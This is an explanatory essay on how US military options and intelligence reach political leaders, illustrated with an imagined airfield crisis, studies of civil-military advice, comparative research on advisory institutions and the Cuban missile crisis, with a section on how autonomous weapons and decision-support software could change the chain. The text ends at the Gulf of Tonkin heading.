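# How Military Options Reach Political Leaders, and How Autonomous Systems Could Change Them in a Crisis

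## Who decides what, and how an option travels from commander to leader

By the time a political leader decides whether to use armed force in a crisis, commanders and their staffs have normally drafted the options. The leader chooses among them using reports that watch officers, analysts and senior officers have sorted and shortened. The people and systems that carry these reports and options up, and decisions back down, form the information chain. Each link usually adds judgement and leaves out detail.

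Armed forces are now putting machines into the chain between commanders and political leaders. Some are weapons that choose and attack targets once a person has switched them on. Others are software that merges sensor data, proposes targets or drafts plans for people who then decide. A machine's effect depends on its place in the chain, so this section describes the chain first. Most of the detail is about the United States because it publishes its law on command and much of its doctrine, the official guidance on how staffs should work. Other states have different arrangements, which can't be inferred from the American ones.

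### The levels of decision

Military writers sort decisions by level. The table gives the question for each level, using a missile strike on an ally's airfield as the example.

| Level | Question | Who answers it in the United States | After a strike on an ally's airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand strategic | What does the country want, and which diplomatic, economic and military means should serve that aim? | The president, with the National Security Council | Whether to retaliate at all, and what outcome to seek |
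| Strategic | What must the armed forces achieve, and with which forces? | The secretary of defense, on senior military advice | Whether to take air defences from another region |
| Operational | How should a campaign link battles to those objectives? | The combatant commander, who commands all US forces in a region or function | In what order to reinforce, defend and strike |
| Tactical | How does this unit win this engagement? | Commanders of ships, squadrons and batteries | Which launcher to hit, and with what weapon |

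"Grand strategic" is an older British term. US doctrine mostly uses the term "national strategic" and treats it as the upper part of a single strategic level. Current British doctrine, set out in the sixth edition of the Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine*, also has three levels (strategic, operational and tactical) and divides strategy by scope. National strategy combines all the instruments of power. Defence strategy covers both running and using the armed forces, and military strategy is the part of it that directs forces in campaigns.

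The British and American systems differ in practice at the next level down. In Britain, a joint commander is responsible for the operational level, with a task force commander below in the theatre. An American combatant commander also plans campaigns, but writes strategy for a whole region as well, and so appears in two rows of the table. British staffs use allied doctrine where they can, so NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) is the nearest British counterpart to the American planning manual.

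The lines between the strategic, operational and tactical levels are not firm. The operational level is a fairly recent idea, because strategy and tactics were enough when a country fielded one army and fought its battles in sequence. The Australian Army Research Centre's *does operational level exist* treats the level as contingent rather than universal. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that political necessity may lead the strategic level to bypass the operational level and direct single tactical actions. One would expect this in a crisis, when a president may want to decide personally whether to hit a single launcher, even though it is a tactical target.

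### The chain of command in US law

Under the *Combatant commands* provisions of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and from the secretary to the combatant commander, unless the president directs otherwise. (The statute uses "Secretary of Defense"; some documents, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), use the newer name "Department of War".) The armed services are not in this chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on control of the military explains that the military departments organise, train and equip forces and provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct the operations. Congress settled this arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, after the failed hostage rescue in Iran and the invasion of Grenada had exposed how poorly the services worked together.

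The first duty the statute lists for a combatant commander is to produce plans for using the armed forces. The same officer commands the forces that execute those plans, so the person drafting the options normally has the knowledge and preferences of someone who will have to carry them out.

Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* provisions, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense. The chairman outranks every other officer but may not command any of the armed forces. Section 163 lets the president route messages to and from the combatant commanders through the chairman. It also lets the secretary ask the chairman to oversee the commands, but states that this "does not confer any command authority on the Chairman". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021)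 on commanding operations says that the chairman transmits the secretary's orders to the commanders. The chairman also speaks for the commanders in Washington on what their operations require.

Congress also made some provision for disagreement. Any of the other Joint Chiefs, who are mainly the heads of the services, may submit advice that differs from the chairman's, and the chairman must present both to the president at the same time. Combatant commanders are not members of the Joint Chiefs, and section 151 does not give them this right. The chairman consults them "as necessary" and reports the range of military opinion as the chairman considers appropriate. A regional commander who objects to Washington's changes to a plan must either rely on the chairman's judgement about whether to report the objection or raise it directly with the secretary or the president, to whom the commander answers.

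### Plans made before the crisis

Planners do much of their work before anything has happened. Their manual is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. The December 2020 edition is public, but a later one may have replaced it, since the full list of joint publications can be viewed only with a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*. The manual sets out the normal way of working, but commanders may depart from it, because the same page describes doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount.

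Older manuals contrasted deliberate planning, which staffs did in peacetime, with crisis action planning. The newer terms are campaign, contingency and crisis planning. Campaign plans organise a command's daily activity, and contingency plans prepare for events that might occur, such as an attack on an ally. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a commercial digest of the doctrine, describes the process as generally the same for all three. The difference is that peacetime planners mostly set their own timetable, whereas outside events drive crisis planning and almost always leave planners short of time. In peacetime, civilian officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense review plans in detail before the secretary approves them. According to *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016), a study of how presidents receive military advice, this review adds weeks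 and months. There isn't time for such a long review in a crisis.

Planners can develop a plan to any of four levels of detail. The least detailed is the commander's estimate, which sets out possible courses of action and usually recommends one. A course of action is one way of carrying out the mission, with forces, timing and risks. A base plan describes a single concept of operations with the main forces and a rough timeline. A concept plan is an abbreviated operation plan, which staffs would have to expand before anyone could execute it. A full operation plan includes all the annexes and a schedule, known as time-phased force and deployment data, that fixes which units move, in what order and by what transport. When a secretary of defense tells a president that "there is a plan", it may be a full operation plan with ships allotted or a few pages outlining possible courses of action.

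The manual also tells planners to prepare smaller moves in advance. Flexible deterrent options are for use when an adversary seems to be preparing something. They combine diplomatic, informational, military and economic steps, such as recalling an ambassador, publishing satellite images, flying more reconnaissance and freezing assets. Leaders can take these steps singly or together, and can increase or reverse them. The aim is to settle the matter without a fight. Flexible response options are for use after an attack, or when a threat has become acute. They are mostly military, and planners build them to scale up or down so that leaders can choose quickly. A known danger with both kinds is that an adversary may read a move meant to deter as the start of an attack. Both also rest on assumptions written down months or years earlier, such as which bases would be open or what the adversary would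 want.

### One crisis, step by step

Suppose missiles strike a US ally's airfield at 2:10 a.m. An American detachment of refuelling aircraft shares the base. A hostile neighbour and a militia on a disputed stretch of coast both have missile brigades within range. The events and numbers are imaginary. The steps follow US law and doctrine, but in a real crisis they would overlap and repeat.

In the first report, the detachment's duty officer says there were about nine explosions, one aircraft is on fire and two Americans are hurt. US forces have a special message format for incidents of national importance, which takes the news directly to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's watch floor, while the same news goes up the ordinary chain of command. Speed matters more than completeness at this stage, so the duty officer gives only a provisional time, place and count, and leaves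 out nearly everything the sensors recorded. One radar traced the missiles to the neighbour's territory, while another, working at the edge of its range, put the launch closer to the militia's coast.

Some hours later the combatant commander sends up a commander's assessment. The intelligence staff has added an explanation, "probably the neighbour's missile brigade", and the operations staff has listed the forces at hand and how soon each could act. The word "probably" is now the only trace of the two radar tracks. A reader in Washington can tell that there is some doubt but not what it consists of, and would have to know to ask.

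The White House now wants options. Formally, the president or the secretary gives guidance and the chairman transmits it, typically in a warning order that tells the command to start developing courses of action. Civilians add the purpose at this stage, which here is to stop further attacks without widening the war, with something ready within 72 hours. The command receives that purpose but not the discussion that produced it. Doctrine expects a clear end state before detailed planning starts, but presidents often cannot name one until they know what each option would require and risk. Davidson and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", and it is one of several ways practice departs from doctrine.

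Planners in the command's J5 directorate then go through the seven steps of the joint planning process. They start planning, analyse the mission, develop courses of action, wargame each one with the staff, compare the results, get the commander's approval for one of them, and write the plan or order. Each course of action must be adequate to the mission, feasible with the forces and time available, acceptable in cost and risk, distinguishable from the others, and complete.

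The J5 develops three courses of action from an old contingency plan. The first sends fighters and an air-defence battery to the ally and makes the move public. The second strikes the launchers that probably fired. The third also strikes command posts and air-defence radars, to protect the attacking aircraft. The planners have added forces, timings and risks. They have discarded a blockade and a cyberattack because neither could begin within 72 hours, and the president may never learn that anyone considered them. In the estimate sent up the chain of command, the commander recommends the third course and mentions in one line that the neighbour fired again at once in one run of the wargame.

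In Washington the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, reads the estimate with military needs in the rest of the world in mind. A regional command doesn't have that global picture, and Davidson and colleagues observe that its planners often wrongly assume the Joint Staff will put their demands ahead of everyone else's. The Joint Staff can point out, for example, that another theatre is counting on the same air-defence battery. White House staff are often tempted to go straight to the regional command for options, but they then miss this kind of information.

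Civilian officials in the secretary's office examine the options too. They and the Joint Staff have a reason to settle their differences before the White House hears of them. "If we're on the same page, we have two votes," a former senior Pentagon official told Davidson and colleagues. As a result, the president may not hear about a disagreement worth knowing about. By the end of the review, each course of action has become an option, a page or so that states an aim, a cost and a risk.

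The options then reach the National Security Council, whose members include the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense. Committees do the preparatory work, starting with officials at assistant-secretary level, followed by the deputies committee and then the principals committee, which is in effect the Council without the president. Only the president or a department's head can give that department orders, so these committees often have to proceed by consensus. The combatant commands have no seat on the deputies committee.

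Other departments now add information and options that the military papers lack. State reports that the ally wants a response but fears another salvo, and Treasury offers sanctions. The director of national intelligence, who like the chairman advises the Council by law, brings an assessment from the intelligence agencies. It may still include the second radar track, and because it came up by a separate route, it is one of the few checks on the command's own account. Meanwhile, staff have cut the estimate to a two-page paper and may have removed the word "probably".

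The president picks the second option but takes one launcher off the target list because it stands near a town, and delays the strike by a day while the ally's foreign minister talks to the neighbour. Both changes are sensible, but no staff has wargamed the resulting course of action, and the launchers may have moved by morning.

Finally, the secretary gives the order and the chairman transmits it as an execute order. Staffs add timings, forces and rules of engagement (the instructions on when and how units may use force), and the combatant command turns these into tasks for ships and squadrons. Most of the president's reasons are lost in this process. A squadron commander learns that one launcher is off limits, but may not learn whether the reason was civilians, diplomacy or doubtful intelligence. The commander would need to know the reason to decide what to do if the launcher drove out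 of the town.

### The battle network beneath the chain

A battle network operates beneath these papers and meetings. It consists of the linked equipment and people that a force uses to find and strike targets. Todd Harrison's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* (CSIS, 2021) divides it into five elements: sensors, communications, processing, decision and effects. One aircraft can belong to several elements, as the E-3 airborne radar plane does by both sensing and processing.

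Sensors supply the data for the first report at the start of the chain, and at the end they collect evidence of whether a strike worked. Their data has to be processed before the commander can assess it. Satellite radar data, for example, is unreadable until a computer turns it into an image. CSIS adds that the output is sometimes a set of numbers with statistical confidence attached, and no image. Somewhere on the way to the president, a person has to put those numbers into words, which can change their meaning considerably.

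Every step relies on communications, but delay matters much more at some steps than at others. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit and return to Earth. That lag can hamper efforts to pass tracking data for missile defence, but it does not matter to a meeting of the National Security Council.

The effects element carries out the order, and the capabilities it contains also shape the options. Cyberattacks and jamming can be reversible and hard for outsiders to see, so some people consider them less escalatory. Their effects are also hard to verify, so a president who chooses one may wait longer to learn whether it worked.

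Harrison devised the framework for a debate about what equipment to buy, and its decision element fits awkwardly when applied to a whole government. In most engagements, a pilot or battery commander makes the decision. The president's decision sits above the network and sets its limits, but it also depends on the network, because the evidence in the president's two-page paper began as sensor data in the same network that will guide the missiles.

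An adversary can exploit that dependence. Dougherty (2021), in *More than Half the Battle*, describes Chinese and Russian concepts for attacking satellites, computer networks and radio links at the start of a war, partly to disrupt the enemy's ability to make decisions. The walk-through above assumed that reports arrive late and shortened, but in a war between major powers some would not arrive and others would be false.

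### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can alter this chain in different ways. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system sorts information or suggests targets or courses of action, but a person decides.

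The clearest existing examples of the weapon are close-in defences such as the rapid-firing guns on warships. CSIS notes that some of these systems have to respond too quickly for a human to take part. If the airfield had had a gun of this type in automatic mode, it would have fired at the incoming missiles at nine minutes past two without anyone at the base or in Washington deciding at that moment. People would have made the decision earlier, when they approved the weapon, wrote the conditions for its use and switched it on. This is prior delegation, meaning permission given before an event to act without asking again. The leader would first learn of the action from a report.

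Delegating the decision to fire rarely raises a political question when the weapon is a gun that shoots at missiles, but it would with a drone that could cross the border and hunt for launchers, whatever rules a state has for such delegation. In the airfield crisis, the National Security Council took most of a day to decide on a strike across the border. If that drone had been on patrol, whoever set its search area and list of targets, perhaps weeks before, would have made much of that decision.

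Decision support changes what the decider sees but not who has the legal authority to decide. Software that compares radar tracks might have discarded the second one as noise before an analyst looked at it. A planning tool might have found a way to start the cyberattack within 72 hours, which would have given the president a fourth option. Or it might have produced the same three courses of action in ten minutes, without any staff officer thinking hard about them. In each case the same officials would sign the same orders, and the paper in front of the president would look much as it does now.

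Some cases fall close to the border between the two. A person can make out objects only within about two miles. Beyond that range, a fighter pilot depends on a computer that compares radar signatures with a database and labels each contact friend, foe or non-combatant. The pilot can fire based on that label alone. The pilot formally makes the decision, but how much judgement the pilot adds depends on the time available and on whether another sensor could confirm the label.

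Software can also make decisions that involve no weapon. CSIS counts redirecting a sensor among the "relatively benign" choices that software can make without human input. If software had turned the second radar elsewhere at five past two, the track pointing to the militia's coast would never have existed, and nobody higher up could have asked about it.

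## What interviews and comparative studies show about military advice

People who have worked in the information chain describe a less orderly process than law and doctrine suggest. Davidson and colleagues based their 2016 study on such accounts. They held a dozen structured interviews with unnamed retired leaders, including national security advisers, secretaries of defense and combatant commanders. They also ran focus groups with mid-level planners and a one-day workshop for officials from many agencies. Davidson had overseen the review of US war plans at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2012, during some of the disputes the study covers.

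### Options first or aims first

The study's central finding is that presidents want rough options before they settle on an aim, but planners want to know the aim before they draft any. This mismatch is behind the "chicken-and-egg dilemma". General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called both habits "hard-wired".

Officers have good reason to wait, because they can't work out how many ships to send without knowing what the ships are for. The detailed work is also slow, because planners have to calculate which units can move, when, and what will supply them. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, employed more than a hundred planners in 2013, and staffs like this one also have to keep other plans up to date. White House officials who wait weeks for an answer sometimes suspect that the Pentagon is stalling.

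When civilians press for a quick estimate, officers tend to answer cautiously. "The military will give you two options: nonintervention or World War III," a former State Department official complained. The two sides clash partly because planners think a large force is safer, since it should win faster and lose fewer people, while civilians often assume that sending fewer troops means fewer casualties. In 1992, military estimates put the force needed to intervene in Bosnia at 400,000 troops, a figure that "paralyzed" the Clinton administration, according to Davidson and colleagues. An estimate that high can prevent an intervention even if it was calculated honestly.

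Sometimes political leaders receive no military options. James Steinberg, a deputy national security adviser under Clinton, recalled that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. The administration gave most of the work to the CIA instead. A former official in George W. Bush's White House described a similar deadlock over the killings in Darfur. Military advisers would not discuss options without a formal request, and civilians assumed that a formal request would leak, so nobody made one.

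### One plan in three sizes

Under doctrine, a combatant commander should send up several courses of action. According to Davidson and colleagues, when time is short, planners often work out only the preferred one thoroughly and add less detailed "high" and "low" variants. Each separate course would need its own deployment schedule and wargame, whereas a variant can reuse most of the first plan. The president then sees three options that differ in size but share an aim and a theory of how to reach it, and staffs hardly consider other end states.

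The best-known example comes from the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. The military offered President Obama 20,000 more troops for a mixed counterterrorism mission, 40,000 for counterinsurgency, or 85,000 for a larger counterinsurgency effort. The largest number was politically impossible, and the uniformed leadership immediately backed the middle one. "I have one option that was framed as three options," Obama told the joint chiefs. He eventually approved 30,000 and spent a day dictating a five-page order so that nobody could reinterpret it. This account comes largely from the journalist Bob Woodward's book *Obama's Wars*, which relies on what insiders chose to tell him. The review lasted months, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation for such a narrow choice. Officers who already prefer one option also have reason to place it between two unattractive ones.

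An option can also lack the Joint Staff's global view even when the White House goes through the proper channel, because the Joint Staff often passes the request to the regional command. The commander may then recommend, in good faith, a force that the country can't spare. Such an option leaves out the effects of taking that force away from its other uses. For example, moving a carrier group out of the Pacific weakens deterrence in Asia, and moving reconnaissance aircraft may leave troops elsewhere without cover.

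Davidson and colleagues want every option paper to state that cost, along with the problem, the concept, the forces, the risks and the date by which the president must decide. They would also add a round of rough options before detailed planning starts. They acknowledge that nobody can be sure a rough option will work until someone has done the slow calculations. Machine drafting might shorten those calculations, but the president would still have to choose an aim.

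### Syria, 2011 to 2013

Planners worked on the civil war in Syria for more than two years without a firm aim. In March 2011, on guidance from the National Security Council, the secretary of defense and the Joint Staff began crisis action planning, a process designed for sudden emergencies. The Council never formally said it intended to intervene. Sean Carmody, an army major who later studied the planning, concluded that without such a statement no organisation could plan effectively for the government as a whole. White House officials kept asking for new options instead of choosing a course. They were deeply unsure what would work, and choosing would have meant handing some control to the agencies that had to carry out the decision.

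Meanwhile, conditions in the war kept changing. Every option assumes certain facts, and a plan to protect a rebel-held district, for example, is useless once the district has fallen. Planners call such options "overtaken by events", and according to Davidson and colleagues, this happened to many of the Syrian options.

In July 2013, 28 months after planning began, Dempsey set out five options in a public letter to Senator Carl Levin, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He wrote it under pressure from Congress. According to *Dempsey Reluctantly Details Syria Options* (2013), a Military.com news report, Senator John McCain had said he would hold up Dempsey's reappointment because the general would not give his personal opinion on what the United States should do. Dempsey (2013) replied to the senators' request within a day. The table summarizes his letter.

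| Option | Forces | Estimated cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and advise the opposition | Several hundred to several thousand troops | $500 million a year at first | Extremists gain new capabilities; attacks across the border |
| Limited strikes from a distance | Hundreds of aircraft, ships and submarines, with support | Billions, depending on duration | The regime disperses its forces and holds out; civilian deaths |
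| No-fly zone | Hundreds of aircraft, with support | $500 million at first, then up to $1 billion a month | Lost aircraft; little effect on a regime that relies mainly on artillery, mortars and missiles |
| Buffer zones near the borders | A limited no-fly zone and thousands of ground troops, possibly based outside Syria | Over $1 billion a month | Shelling of crowded refugees; bases for extremists |
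| Control of chemical weapons | A no-fly zone, strikes and thousands of ground troops | Over $1 billion a month | Only partial control; US troops on the ground |

Davidson and colleagues admire Dempsey's letter as the short, clear document many civilians had been waiting for, and describe its five options as distinct, each with its own end state. The letter only partly supports that description. Dempsey wrote that all five would probably serve the same "narrow military objective" of helping the opposition and putting more pressure on the regime. The options also overlap, since the buffer zones and the control of chemical weapons both require some form of no-fly zone. He warned that some options might not be feasible without weakening security elsewhere, but did not say which options or where.

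Dempsey noted that classified versions of all five options had already gone to the National Security Staff for the president and his principal advisers to consider, and that Congress had been briefed on them. His letter set out the choices publicly in plain language. It doesn't show how clear the classified papers were, or whether a better paper would have produced a decision. The president may have understood the options well and disliked them all. CSIS's *US Options in Syria* noted that the letter matched what other senior officers were telling reporters in background briefings and reflected the official stance of many in the Joint Staff.

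### Skipping levels by video

A leader who finds the chain slow can go around it. In his second term, George W. Bush held regular video conferences with the head of Central Command to get updates on the Iraq War. A president who speaks directly to the commander can ask what "probably" means. But according to Davidson and colleagues, the calls left important members of the National Security Council uninformed and bypassed the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. These people knew which forces were available and how long they would take to arrive, and the government needed them to carry out decisions. The only source for the episode is an unnamed former combatant commander, and the study gives no example of a decision that was worse as a result.

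There is better evidence about White House staff contacting commands directly. Davidson and colleagues say this practice came up in all their conversations with former combatant commanders. Video links, live surveillance pictures and instant messages let a staff member question an officer several levels down. The officer can insist on a formal request, which may not be answered before the staff member's next meeting, or answer at once and risk contradicting analysis the Pentagon hasn't finished. At the start of the Libya campaign in 2011, Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, lost his temper over such questions and told White House officials, "You can't use a screwdriver reaching from D.C. to Libya."

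Video can also bring more people into the conversation. General Stanley McChrystal, who led US special operations forces against al-Qaeda, ran a video conference six days a week with about 7,000 participants from many agencies. Units had to explain what they had done and why, and subordinates who had heard the reasoning could then act without asking. In the airfield crisis, a squadron commander who had listened to such a discussion would have known why the president had spared one launcher. But McChrystal's command already had a settled mission, and few presidents would want thousands of people listening while they decide whether to fight.

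### Rival views of who should decide what

These quarrels stem from a disagreement about how civilians and officers should divide their work. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should set policy and leave the conduct of campaigns to professional officers, who in return should stay out of politics. He called this "objective control". Officers still study the book, and many see detailed questions from civilians as meddling.

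Supporters of giving commanders wide freedom often cite the Gulf War of 1991, when the White House left General Norman Schwarzkopf almost free to plan and end the campaign. The fighting went well, but Schwarzkopf entered the ceasefire talks without clear guidance from the White House or instructions from the State Department, and agreed that Iraq could keep flying helicopters. Iraqi forces used them against Shia and Kurdish rebels and killed thousands. The agreement on helicopters helped decide who would rule southern Iraq, even though it looks like a technical matter for a general.

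Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, took the opposite view in *Supreme Command* (2002). He described good wartime leadership as an "unequal dialogue" in which officers give their frank opinions and civilians question military plans closely and sometimes overrule them. In his view, civilians may still hold back out of prudence, but no principle bars them from intervening in military matters.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when only civilians speak freely. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, bargained constantly with the head of Central Command and cut the planned force from 385,000 to 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief, thought stabilising the country would take between 350,000 and 500,000 troops. Rumsfeld rejected the estimate in public, and the other chiefs endorsed the plan. Davidson and colleagues class this as groupthink,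 in which a group values agreement above candour. Rumsfeld certainly asked questions, but officers had learned that the unwelcome answers on which Cohen's model depends could end a career.

### How presidents bargain with generals

Huntington and Cohen were mainly concerned with how the civil-military relationship ought to work. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, examined what presidents do when they want something their generals oppose. He studied the later years of the Iraq War under Bush and Obama, drawing on declassified documents and dozens of interviews, including some with three commanders of the coalition forces and several members of the Joint Chiefs. One of his objections to Cohen is that the leaders Cohen studied were all able and willing to overrule or dismiss their generals, whereas most presidents worry more about the political consequences.

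Rejecting military advice can do a president serious political harm because Americans trust the military more than the presidency. In polls taken during the Iraq War, an average of 76% expressed high confidence in the military and 40% in the presidency. In one survey, 83% of civilians said that a president at war should "basically follow the advice of the generals". Officers can use this trust by speaking to the press or by sharing their doubts with members of Congress and retired colleagues. They can also work within the chain of command by exaggerating the cost of an option they dislike or by carrying out an order slowly. Even a loyal officer's private disagreement can hurt a president if it leaks. McCain's pressure on Dempsey is a mild example of Congress bringing military views into the open.

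Payne identified four ways in which both presidents managed the problem:

- Deferring means accepting what the military wants.
- Horse-trading means bargaining, for example over troop numbers.
- Side-stepping means turning to other advisers who are more sympathetic.
- Stacking the deck means arranging matters so that the military recommends what the president already prefers.

These tactics make military advice less informative. If a president has arranged in advance for the generals to agree, an outsider can learn very little from their agreement about whether a plan is sound. A troop number reached by bargaining may not match any plan that a staff has tested. The Afghan figure of 30,000 was such a compromise, which Gates put together after relations between the White House and the Pentagon had deteriorated.

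Payne chose the Iraq war because it mattered to voters, produced open friction, and was fought under two presidents with opposite aims. These features make the case useful for identifying the tactics but a poor basis for estimating how common they are. The decisions he studied also took weeks or months. In a crisis lasting a few hours, there would be less time to bargain, and a president might simply defer to military advisers.

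### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence of what people expected from one another. They can show that a White House aide took a slow answer for obstruction, or that a general took a request for rough options as a sign that the president had no strategy, which manuals don't record. The accounts Davidson and colleagues gathered are more convincing because people on opposite sides describe the same mismatch, though each side tends to blame the other.

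The interviews are much weaker evidence of how often the trouble occurs. A dozen people can't represent every crisis since the 1980s, and they are likely to remember the ones that went badly. They also know how events turned out and have reputations to protect. Anonymity may have made them more candid, but it prevents readers from checking whether a speaker was in the room. It helps that Payne names some of his interviewees and can compare their memories with documents.

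Interviews also can't show what would have happened under a different procedure. A retired official may sincerely believe that better options would have changed policy on Syria, but never saw what leaders would have done with them. Researchers can learn whether the way advice is organised affects results only by comparing many crises under different arrangements, preferably in more than one country.

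### Comparing advisory systems across countries

The political scientist Tyler Jost sorts governments by how information moves between leaders and the agencies that deal with diplomacy, defence and intelligence. In an integrated system, the agencies take part in the leader's deliberations and can see and challenge each other's reports. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but can't check the others. In a fragmented system, the leader keeps the agencies at a distance and decides without much of what they know.

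In the airfield crisis, an integrated system would let an intelligence officer who knew of the second radar track challenge the command's view before the president decided. In a siloed system, the president might receive two conflicting reports that no official had compared. In a fragmented system, the president might never hear of the track, and after a few such experiences analysts would have little reason to look for such evidence.

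*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025) reviews the book in which Jost tests the idea, using data on the advisory institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. In crises they started themselves, states with integrated institutions achieved their main objectives more often than other states did. The type of institution predicted results better than whether the country was a democracy. Nearly two in five of the leaders in office since 1946 changed their advisory institutions enough to move them from one type to another.

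China provides a useful comparison because it remained a one-party state while its advisory system changed. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) examines three episodes. In 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion by the Nationalists on Taiwan, Mao Zedong still had integrated institutions and avoided serious misjudgement. By 1969 he distrusted the party's officials and had shut them out. He wrongly expected that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would make Moscow ease tensions. Chinese diplomats had quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was as severe as he believed. By 2001, during the dispute with Washington over an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft, China's institutions were siloed, and its leaders were too confident about how the United States would respond.

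Mao was in charge in both 1962 and 1969, so his personality alone can't explain the difference, but his state of mind might. He broke up the advisory system because he feared disloyalty, and the same fear could have distorted his judgement whatever his officials told him. This problem affects the whole method, because leaders choose their institutions and whatever drives that choice may also affect how they handle a crisis. The statistics also depend on researchers' judgements about what each state wanted and whether it got it.

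The book's other cases follow a similar pattern. According to Mastro, Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined India's defence advisers before the 1962 war with China, and Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif had no good way to test his army's advice before the Kargil War of 1999. In the United States, Dwight Eisenhower used a strong National Security Council in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, while Lyndon Johnson made much of his Vietnam policy at informal Tuesday lunches. By this reasoning, a president who relies on video calls with a single commander gives up some of the protection of an integrated system.

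Well-informed officials who sit in on decisions can embarrass a leader or, in some countries, help to remove one. Jost argues that leaders who fear their officials therefore accept worse information in return for safety. This fits Payne's finding that American presidents sidestep advisers who might oppose them, although presidents risk a bad headline or a lost election rather than a coup.

The same internal barriers can garble what a state tells its adversary. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) uses sources from six countries to compare India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, before and after India reformed its institutions. It finds that when agencies share little information and nobody oversees them properly, the government's signals abroad become less clear. A leader may therefore choose a limited option and still fail to convey to the other side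 that it is limited.

Mastro finds Jost's argument convincing but thinks it overestimates how much officials know. Agencies often lack crucial facts or interpret the same facts differently. A leader can also receive accurate advice and explain it away, because people tend to fit new information to what they already believe. She adds that it is still unclear which kind of bureaucracy can assemble information fastest, or how much information a leader needs before deciding. In the airfield crisis, an argument between the command and the intelligence agencies over one faint radar track might have taken most of an afternoon, and the launchers could have moved in that time.

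## Records of past crises: what leaders were told and what was true

Minutes, message logs and computer tapes, unlike interviews, date from before anyone knew how a crisis would end. Where enough of them survive, historians can compare what a leader was told with what had happened. Four American cases left unusually full records. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, a president had to decide whether to attack. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, a ship's captain used authority he already held to open fire. In November 1979, officers judged a missile warning false before it reached the president.

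### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy heard about them on the morning of 16 October. That first report was accurate, and the serious mistakes were about things that aerial photographs couldn't show.

The Joint Chiefs wanted a large attack from the start. On the first day they agreed that they would rather do nothing than strike only the medium-range missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and his deputy spent 40 minutes before an evening meeting at the White House outlining three courses of action: diplomacy, a blockade with open surveillance, and an attack. So the blockade option came from two civilians, while the military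 staffs were working on versions of a strike.

Four days later McNamara argued for the blockade before the full council. According to the National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, he conceded that it would cause political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker. But he said it would upset allies least and would avoid a sudden attack that might provoke the Soviet Union and lead to general war. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. He asked General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how many missiles an air strike could destroy.

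He got his fullest answer on 21 October from General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike. In the account reproduced in Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Sweeney was certain the strike would succeed but did not expect it to destroy every known missile, even in ideal conditions. Taylor said the best the military could offer was 90% of the known missiles. Intelligence had located only about 30 of the 48 or so that officials assumed were on the island. On those figures a strike would have destroyed 27 missiles and missed about 21, most of them because nobody knew where they were. (The Soviet Union later shipped 42 home, so the assumed total was slightly too high.)

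The 90% figure could easily have misled Kennedy if he had seen it alone. That afternoon Taylor told the other chiefs that Sweeney wanted 150 more aircraft to get the missiles and 500 for "the whole job". When the chiefs discussed the chances of getting the known targets, the head of the air force answered "90 percent", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. He could have meant that nine in ten of the known missiles would be destroyed, or that there was a 90% chance of destroying them all. The notes don't show which he meant, and the transcripts they were made from in 1976 were apparently destroyed afterwards. But Kennedy could ask the commander directly, and he also heard how many missiles were missing from the count.

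The influence of Sweeney's estimate on Kennedy's decision is harder to judge. Kennedy was already leaning towards the blockade on 20 October, and McNamara's case for it rested mainly on concerns about allies and escalation. The estimate probably confirmed a choice that Kennedy had nearly made. He announced the blockade on 22 October and kept the strike ready.

The chain failed more seriously over nuclear warheads. On 27 October the chiefs recommended attacking within 36 hours, with 1,080 sorties on the first day and an invasion to follow. According to Time, they believed the CIA's estimate that no warheads had arrived, but 162 were already in Cuba. American photo analysts had spotted short-range Luna missiles on 25 October, but policymakers learned only in 1992 that the missiles' nuclear warheads were also there, as the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*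 notes. An invasion force could have met nuclear weapons on the beaches, and Kennedy wasn't warned because nobody in the American chain knew the warheads were there.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

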